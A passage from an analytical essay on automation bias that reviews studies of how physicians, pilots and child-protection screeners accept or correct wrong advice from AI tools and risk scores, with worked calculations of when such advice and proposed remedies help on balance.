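The Pakistani trial also does not show that the physicians gave ChatGPT more weight than its accuracy justified. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial in Pakistan, in which 58 AI-trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it. A physician who knew this would have good reason to defer to such a model on written cases, and planted errors would mislead them just as false alerts misled the clinician with the best criteria. However, the physicians in Qazi's trial could check the advice against reference sources, and the errors were clinically significant. The trial is strong evidence that trained physicians accept wrong advice, but much weaker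 evidence that they favour advice from machines.

The objection fits omission errors less well. Skitka's aid failed to announce six events, so it gave the students no information about them. These students missed events that students without an aid nearly always caught, because they had come to rely on the aid to alert them.

### When outcomes contradict the software

Signal detection theory assumes that people know how reliable a system is. Physicians could learn this by watching what happens to patients, and *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. In two online experiments, 223 physicians (105 in the first and 118 in the second) each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The physicians read that an AI had classified each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient,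 the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive". Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the recovery rates differed by 50 percentage points, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

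At these rates, a physician with 30 patients in each group would leave about 13 of the "less sensitive" ones untreated, and six or seven of them would stay ill although the drug would have cured them. The physicians' choices also made the labels look right. Because they treated the other group more often, about 65% of it would recover, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" group. To discover the error, they had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

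In the second experiment, the drug was useless and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the totals no longer favoured either group. Physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the right answer was zero. Sixty patients are too few to reveal a small difference between two groups, but enough to raise doubts about a supposedly powerful drug when untreated patients do just as well.

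Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have acted reasonably. Physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and here they knew nothing about the disease except the label. Nobody told them whether the system was experimental, so they may have assumed it had passed its tests. This justifies their treatment choices better than their ratings, which they gave after seeing all the outcomes. The participants also came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession.

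No group in the experiments received the labels from a human. But in an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public showed the same pattern with labels that weren't explicitly described as coming from AI. That again suggests that people find it hard to discard a classification, wherever it comes from.

### What adds to the weight

One cause of automation bias is the effort of checking recommendations. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, describe the bias as using automation in place of a vigilant search for information. Checking takes time on every case but helps only when the recommendation is wrong, so a busy clinician can skip it for weeks without visible harm.

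Misplaced trust explains less than one might expect. The students in Skitka's study thought their aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed its wrong instructions. In Vinas's first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of the system's reliability predicted how they treated patients. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. People can doubt a recommendation and still find it hard to refute in the time available.

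Fluent writing may also lead people to accept wrong recommendations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Persuasive explanations led laypeople to trust the tool's conclusions, right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

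A person's sense of their own responsibility also seems to matter. The students in Skitka's study made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly test scenarios. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create that feeling by imposing accountability, performance did not change significantly, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

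The pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that were not there but that they would have expected to see. A clinician who tells a later inquiry in good faith that the patient's breathing supported the alert may likewise be recalling what the alert led her to expect. This is another reason to record her own view before she sees the alert.

Not everyone accepts AI advice too readily. In a 2025 study that the nurses' study discusses, Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists relied little on AI advice and mostly trusted their own judgment. Ignoring good advice also leads to errors, but these are harder to notice because they look like ordinary human mistakes.

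### Does a second person help?

In theory, a second person should help a lot. In another of Skitka's flight experiments, participants missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time.

That experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and found no significant difference in either kind of error. Each pair had a pilot, who pressed all the buttons, and a co-pilot, who was told to help monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. The multiplication problems probably also distracted the co-pilots from monitoring. The students worked together for only one session, so the result may not apply to a surgical team with years of practice in challenging one another.

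The physicians in the newer trials by Qazi, Gaube and Vinas decided individually, so those trials don't show how teams respond to wrong recommendations. The nearest recent evidence comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied quiz teams of people who could consult two AI systems. Wrong AI advice misled the teams in only 1.7% of the cases where their own first answer was right, and they missed 3.9% of the chances to correct a wrong answer. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, however, teams abandoned more than 10% of their right answers. Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they don't share the same faults, which a quiz team can't check during a game.

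A second opinion can also lead people to reject correct advice. In the experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people who always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation accepted less wrong advice but rejected more correct advice. The result was the same whether the second opinion came from a peer or another AI model. When people could choose when to ask a peer, in some cases they did not reject more correct advice.

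In a hospital, a second person helps most if they have seen something that the first person and the software have not. The charge nurse in Henderson did not provide an independent check, because she was relying on the same alert that she told Hart to follow. Software may also make people consult colleagues less often. In the chest X-ray study that EMJ describes, some radiologists had less need to consult a senior colleague when they used AI, which saves time but removes a chance for somebody to notice an error.

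### When advice helps despite its errors

A system that misleads people can still be worth having if it helps them often enough. Let g be the number of percentage points that correct advice adds to accuracy, l the number that wrong advice removes, and e the share of recommendations that are wrong. The average effect is

(1 − e) × g − e × l,

which is positive as long as e is below g/(g + l). If correct advice adds 10 points and wrong advice removes 25, the limit is 10/35, or about 29%. With 20% of recommendations wrong, accuracy rises by 3 points on average. With 40% wrong, it falls by 4.

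The share of AI feedback that can be wrong before it does more harm than good differs a lot between groups of users. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, so the feedback would help on average until about 74% of it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6, so the limit was about 58%. Participants had committed to an answer before seeing the feedback, which may have reduced the harm from incorrect feedback.

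Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of patient outcomes. If each point of accuracy lost to wrong advice harms patients twice as much as each point gained helps them, the limit in the first example drops from 29% to 17%.

Trials with planted errors cannot supply this average, because the researchers choose e. Qazi and colleagues set e at one half for one group and, ignoring ChatGPT's own mistakes, at zero for the other. In the notation above, the advice changed the first group's accuracy by (g − l)/2 and the second group's by g. The difference, (g + l)/2, was 14 points, so g + l is about 28. Finding the limit also requires g by itself, and measuring that would require a group that worked without ChatGPT.

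The meaning of the 14-point loss depends on g, the unmeasured gain from correct advice. If correct advice added only 5 points, wrong advice would have subtracted 23, and ChatGPT would do harm on average once 18% of its recommendations were wrong. But in the other Pakistani trial, access to a language model added 27.5 points. If g were that large here, the physicians would have done about as well with wrong advice as with none, and nearly all of the measured loss would be a missed benefit. The two trials are too different to combine for a reliable estimate, but because this second case is possible, we can't treat the 14 points as the harm done by giving physicians ChatGPT.

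Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Researchers can plant an error in an easy case that the physician would otherwise have got right, whereas software often fails on cases that people also find hard. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found that in particularly complex cases, both the clinicians' decisions and the software's recommendations were often suboptimal. The clinicians tended to adapt the advice rather than accept or reject it whole, and this helped them overcome the software's poor performance when the advice was presented in some ways. An experiment that records only whether clinicians followed or overrode the advice would miss these adaptations.

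Measuring the net effect requires comparing people who have the software with people who don't, using the errors the software actually makes. The results so far vary widely. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and a later one that found a modest improvement on patient care tasks. The 27.5 points in Pakistan are at the high end. Outside medicine, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check court rulings against defendants who never responded. Reviewers accepted some of the software's mistakes but caught most, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

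Averages like these can hide who benefits. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the gain. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* concludes from earlier imaging studies that junior doctors' decisions improve most when alerts are correct and worsen most when they are wrong. A hospital could therefore introduce a tool that improves its junior doctors' work on average and still find that they made most of the errors that came from following it.

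## Ways to reduce over-reliance, and how well they work

A hospital could stop its doctors from accepting wrong recommendations by switching the software off, but they would lose its correct recommendations too. A useful remedy makes people reject more of the wrong advice without making them reject much of the correct advice. Suppose a remedy raises accuracy by w percentage points in cases where the advice is wrong, and lowers it by c points where the advice is correct. If e is again the share of recommendations that are wrong, the remedy's average effect is

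e × w − (1 − e) × c.

A remedy for over-reliance can make people reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. Here, w is the increase in the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, and c is the increase in the share of correct recommendations that they reject. In an experiment where half the recommendations are wrong, the remedy helps as long as w is larger than c. In a clinic where 10% are wrong, w has to be more than nine times c, so a remedy that helps in the experiment can do harm in the clinic.

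### Confidence cues

The team that ran the Pakistani trial with planted errors has since tested a way to reduce over-reliance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light next to each recommendation.

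According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light's color depends on how confident three language models rate themselves in the recommendation. The models come from different companies, and one is GPT-5.1 itself. The light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the test accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and turn the light red. If the last rating were 80%, the average would be about 88% and the light would be orange.

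Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure averages over all six cases, so it doesn't separate the cues' effect when the advice was wrong from their effect when it was correct. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so the gain on cases with wrong advice minus any loss on cases with correct advice must be about 15 points. If the cues did no harm where the advice was correct, they raised scores by about 15 points where it was wrong, and would raise the average score by 1.5 points in a clinic where 10% of recommendations are wrong. If they lowered scores by 5 points where the advice was correct, they raised them by about 20 where it was wrong, and would lower the clinic's average by 2.5 points.

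The rating models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may rate the wrong answer highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake. Physicians would then see an orange or even a green light next to the wrong answer.

Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one worked. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, gives a reason to doubt that the general accuracy figure helped. In a study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance, stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Showing how it had performed on earlier, similar cases did improve them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. A physician might learn, for example, that a system with 90% overall accuracy was right for only six of the last ten patients on dialysis.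 Participants who saw this kind of information did not report understanding the system better, even though their decisions improved.

Telling people an AI's overall accuracy can also fail to persuade them to use good advice. In the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose substantially after they saw the AI's answers, but only to 49.8%, and most would have done better by copying them.

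### When explanations help

An explanation is supposed to let people judge whether a recommendation is sound, but it can also make the recommendation more convincing whether or not it is sound. The dermatology experiment that Columbia DBMI summarised, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, measured both effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes how 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them and wrong about two.

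Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The last column of the table shows how much of the advice could be wrong before it did more harm than good, calculated with the earlier formula, g/(g + l).

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Share of wrong advice at which the benefit disappears |
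|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 37% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 38% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 39% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 39% |

The written explanations increased the gain and the loss by similar proportions, so the last column hardly changes. People followed the AI more often but became no better at choosing when to follow it. Because the AI was right five times out of six, following it more still helped on average, and the written explanations produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points. But most of the improvement from AI came from recognising harmless moles. Missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone to a doctor unnecessarily, so average accuracy overstates the benefit.

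The misleading explanations rarely contained anything made up. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but a layperson has little way to tell how much is too much. Xu and colleagues add that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

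Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. An AI answer alone raised this by about 26 points and an answer with a written explanation by about 18, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong AI answers barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. The task may explain part of this, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise matters, since the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

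Written explanations did give the physicians a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague or order a test, though the experiment allowed neither.

Radiologists gained more from explanations in a randomised experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases. A control group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

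| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was not. Only the gain for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.)

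Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify errors. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did follow wrong advice far less often than those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses. The researchers suggest that naming five options makes a list look complete, so people stop considering anything else. But radiologists who saw almost no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning led to better results than a bare answer mostly because radiologists accepted more of the correct diagnoses and GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it had to reason step by step.

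These two causes are hard to separate. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, it had no significant advantage, but they note that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit by having the software reason step by step, whether or not radiologists read that reasoning.

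Other studies suggest that explanations bring modest benefits even to specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four improved, but 20 got worse. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, explanations raised participants' confidence but barely changed their accuracy. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* did better with explanations that cited specific evidence from the question, which increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. Such explanations give people something to check. A radiologist can look for the liver lesion identified by the software, but a patient comparing two halves of a mole has to rely on the software to judge what counts as abnormal.

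### Judging first

People can check an explanation more independently if they have already formed their own view. This is a reason to use software as a second opinion, after people have committed to a judgement. The record of that judgement may also matter to a jury.

Xu and colleagues directly compared judging before and after seeing the AI's answer. Half of their participants judged each image alone and then with AI. The others judged it with AI and then again with the AI's answer hidden, so both groups looked twice. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, for the public and for physicians. But participants who saw the AI's answer first did worse when it was wrong, and more of them were right only on images where the AI was right. Among the public, the share of such people was 8.4 percentage points higher than in the group that judged alone first. Among physicians given written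 explanations, it was 19 points higher. The increase for the public was not statistically significant after adjusting for other differences, so the evidence is only suggestive.

People who judge a case before seeing AI advice can still change their minds. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, asked them what to do, and let them reconsider after advice from GPT-4. A later article, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, reports that only 12% initially chose the right course, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 26% would have given a low dose and seen the patient again in a week. Many of the gains after the advice came on this question. A rule that discouraged physicians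 from revising their first answer would have left most of them with the wrong one.

It doesn't prevent over-reliance either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to change a correct independent judgement.

Whether people keep their first judgement depends partly on how sure they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, each additional point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%, so confident people tend to keep their first answer whether or not it is right. In the dermatology experiment, members of the public who were right only when the AI was right had lower initial accuracy than the rest (65.8% against 72.5%). Requiring people to judge first may help this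 group least, because their initial judgements are the weakest. Xu and colleagues suggest that software could request a second human opinion whenever its advice substantially changes a person's initial assessment.

There is also an argument for showing advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions helped significantly if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, and hardly at all afterwards. Early advice can prompt a question that a doctor would otherwise never ask the patient. The tool in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes suggestions while the physician is still gathering information. The best order may depend on whether the evidence is already complete. A radiologist with a finished scan can make a judgment before seeing advice, but a doctor taking a history may lose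 the chance to ask a question if the advice comes later. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, by Zewe, describes a compromise in which the clinician gives a hypothesis and the software then points out other conditions to consider.

### Pauses and alerts

Designers can also slow people down. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with three designs that made people ask for the advice, decide before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. The 199 participants were choosing ingredients to replace in meals, so the stakes were low. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who probably needed it less.

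Clinicians will learn to click through an interruption that appears in every case. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried a more selective design with OpenAI. Its software, AI Consult, runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record and comments on the clinician's decisions. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice that the clinician may read or ignore, and red marks a possible safety problem that the clinician must look at before going on. The clinician still decides what to do. In effect, clinicians judge first and have to pause only in doubtful cases.

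*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, helped run the study.

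The Penda results are stronger evidence than written cases that an alert can help in ordinary practice, where the software makes its natural mistakes. They are weaker evidence about over-reliance, because an overall drop in errors can hide cases in which a mistaken red alert led a clinician to change a correct treatment, or a green screen led one to stop looking for problems. Clinicians who stopped looking would make omission errors like those of Skitka's students.

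### Making people answer for the result

Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied, so requiring clinicians to justify their decisions may not make them check more carefully.

In an experiment reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who had to answer for other parts of the task, or for nothing. The students may have had more room to improve than professional pilots, who perhaps felt responsible already. Neither experiment took place in a hospital, where staff always face the threat of a complaint or lawsuit.

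If the finding also holds in hospitals, measuring how fast nurses respond to sepsis alerts is unlikely to make them examine the alerts more critically. Reviewing whether the treatment suited the patient would work better. Similarly, if clinicians must write a reason only when they override the software, agreeing with it becomes easier, and they are held accountable more for departing from its advice than for being right. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the advice, would remove this imbalance. Requiring human oversight by law doesn't settle what the reviewer is accountable for.

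### What each remedy adds to the working day

Explanations take time to read. Spitzer's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain output. At 240 words a minute, the extra words take about half a minute to read per case, or half an hour a day for a radiologist with 60 daily cases. A compulsory 30-second pause would take about as much time.

Having clinicians judge a case before they see the software's advice adds little work if they would have examined the case anyway, because the only new task is recording their view. It adds much more work if the hospital bought the software to save them that examination.

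A warning light leads to more unnecessary checks when fewer recommendations are wrong. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones. If half of 100 recommendations were wrong, as in the nudge trial, 50 would get a red light, and 40 of those would be wrong. If only ten were wrong, 26 would get a red light, and eight of those would be wrong. At five minutes per check, a clinician would spend 130 minutes finding those eight errors, far less than the 500 minutes needed to check all 100 recommendations. But about two out of three checks would find nothing wrong, and two wrong recommendations would not get a red light.

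The organisation also has to do extra work. Wang recommends telling clinicians how the software performed on similar cases, which requires someone to follow up earlier patients and establish what was actually wrong with them. Penda had to coach its clinicians and encourage them to act on alerts before the tool was useful. Holding clinicians accountable for accuracy requires reviewers. If a senior doctor spends ten minutes reviewing each of three randomly chosen decisions per clinician per day, a team of eight clinicians takes up four hours of that doctor's day.

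Time pressure may also make over-reliance more harmful. In Aubreville's experiment, pathologists under time pressure didn't give in to wrong advice more often, but their performance seemed to suffer more when they did. A hospital that adds half an hour of checking to a full shift therefore has to remove other work. Otherwise it assigns a duty its staff cannot perform, which fails one of the tests Porter and colleagues set for giving somebody a role.

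## Risk scores in child protection and what caseworkers did with them

Most of the experiments on over-reliance lasted an hour or two, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. There is a longer record from real cases in child protection. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using a risk score in August 2016, and several research teams have studied what staff did with the score.

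### How the Allegheny tool works

When someone tells Allegheny County's hotline that a child may be in danger, the county has to decide whether to send an investigator. State law requires it to send one if the allegation is abuse. But most of these reports, which the county calls referrals, allege neglect, and for those it uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the procedure. A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's records and then runs the tool, which gives a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest). The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

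The tool estimates how likely a court is to order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses the child's birth record and records about the alleged perpetrator and everyone in the household, including earlier referrals, court cases and time in jail. It does not use race. The developers worked out which records matter from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Each child in the household gets a score, but the screener sees only the highest one.

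For most families the tool's score is only advice, but at the extremes the screener sees a default decision instead of the score. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves closing the referral. If the score is low and the household has only older children, the default is to close the referral, and this default is easier to depart from. The cut-offs have changed several times.

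Investigators never see the score, so it can't influence what they find in the home. The screener sees it only after reviewing the case, as a second opinion. The supervisor, who makes the decision, gets the score together with the file.

### When the scores were wrong

For at least the first year and a half, a fault set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so a parent with several earlier referrals could count as having none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones tended to be too low. The screeners did not know about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have given.

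When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60% of referrals whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. This seems to have been sensible, because more than half of the investigated families with a score that was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. The county also investigated about the same share of families who should have triggered the high-risk default whatever score the screener saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The fault therefore seems to have caused few omission errors.

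Staff corrected the tool less when it raised a false alarm. The county still investigated 57% of the families for whom the tool wrongly displayed the high-risk default, compared with 66% of all families for whom the tool displayed it. The county would have investigated some of the 57% anyway because of what the caller said, so the figure doesn't show how many needless investigations the fault caused.

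De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners were helped in making up for wrong scores by having heard the call and being able to open the original records, where the data were correct. The screeners had also learned the job without a score. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested whether that experience mattered. Screeners hired after the score was introduced followed it more closely than senior colleagues did, but the study found no evidence that senior screeners were better at making up for wrong scores.

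This is weaker evidence that people can spot errors than it first appears. The benchmark is the tool's own corrected score, which can also be wrong about a family. And a screener who ignored the tool completely would appear to correct its errors, because her decisions would follow the family's record instead of the faulty score. The screeners did not ignore it completely. After the launch, the county investigated 71% of the families whose corrected score was in the high-risk range, up from 58%, while its overall rate stayed at about 45%. Part of that rise may come from a new requirement that a supervisor approve closing a high-risk referral. The screeners may have resisted bad scores partly because they gave only modest weight to any score.

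The screeners' overrides also didn't expose the fault in the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have noticed it if the tool had displayed its inputs, although they might then have stopped opening the original records. A screener could see that a score looked too low for one family, but only the county and the developers could compare thousands of scores with the data behind them.

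### Racial gaps with and without the tool

About half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its population is Black. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
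|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Staff closed referrals for 22% of all Black children and 18% of all white children whom the score alone would have sent to investigation. They also investigated about 13% of all Black children and 19% of all white children whom the score would have left out.

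Interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors give some of the reasons. One screener wanted to close a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so visiting the family would achieve nothing. Another wanted to investigate a mother who had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine, although the tool had set the low-risk default. Many thought the score was too high for families with long public records and adjusted for this. Since Black families tend to have longer records, this adjustment would narrow the gap even if nobody considered race. Some screeners did consider it, because they believed that people report Black families more readily.

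The score-alone policy is hypothetical, and the county says it never meant the tool to replace people. The table also can't show that the tool caused the fall from 11.3 points to 9, since laws and reporting habits were changing too. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to isolate the tool's effect using 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. It narrowed most among families scoring 18 to 20, where it fell by 6 points from about 9 and the change lasted. Across all families, the gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly widened again.

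For removals from home, they had a comparison group. Abuse referrals always lead to an investigation, so the tool can't affect them, but other changes in the county can. The estimated effect is

(change in the racial gap among neglect referrals) − (change in the racial gap among abuse referrals).

Before the tool was introduced, neglect referrals involving Black children were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to end in a removal within three months. That gap then shrank by about 1.8 points, while the gap among abuse referrals shrank by 0.1. The 1.7-point difference between these changes is about half of the original neglect gap, but it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

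The score could help narrow the racial gap in investigations, even though it would widen the gap on its own, because the gap has two parts. Black families have higher scores on average, and before the tool, the county was also more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family with the same score. The high-risk default reduces the second part because it applies to everyone above the cut-off. Since staff kept their discretion, the difference in average scores did not fully carry over into the county's decisions.

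The narrowing does not seem to have come from failing to protect Black children. The share of referrals that the county closed but that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children.

Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose. The estimates have also shrunk. In 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cited a draft in which the gap in removals fell by 73%, but the published figure is 48%. An earlier evaluation for the county, summarised in Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups. That evaluation followed the tool for only 17 months, so it could easily have missed effects of this size.

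### A randomised trial in Colorado

Allegheny introduced its tool for all neglect referrals at once, so researchers there can only compare the periods before and after. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a randomized experiment in a large Colorado county. Three or four teams of about five workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which new referrals to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could look up risk scores only for randomly selected households. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals.

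For each referral, the team heard the full allegation, looked up the score if there was one, and talked until everyone agreed. As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant 48%. There was no default, and teams could skip the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The score gave them little information that they could not have looked up themselves, because it mostly summarised the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation.

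To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. Children averaged 0.166 injury admissions each without the score and 0.034 fewer with it, a fall of 21% (an earlier draft reported 29%). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit that can signal abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high values on this index fell by 60%, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

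The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate more families with high scores. When they had the score, the children whose referrals they closed went on to have fewer of these hospital visits. Investigators, who never saw the score, found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, and in 6% when it did not.

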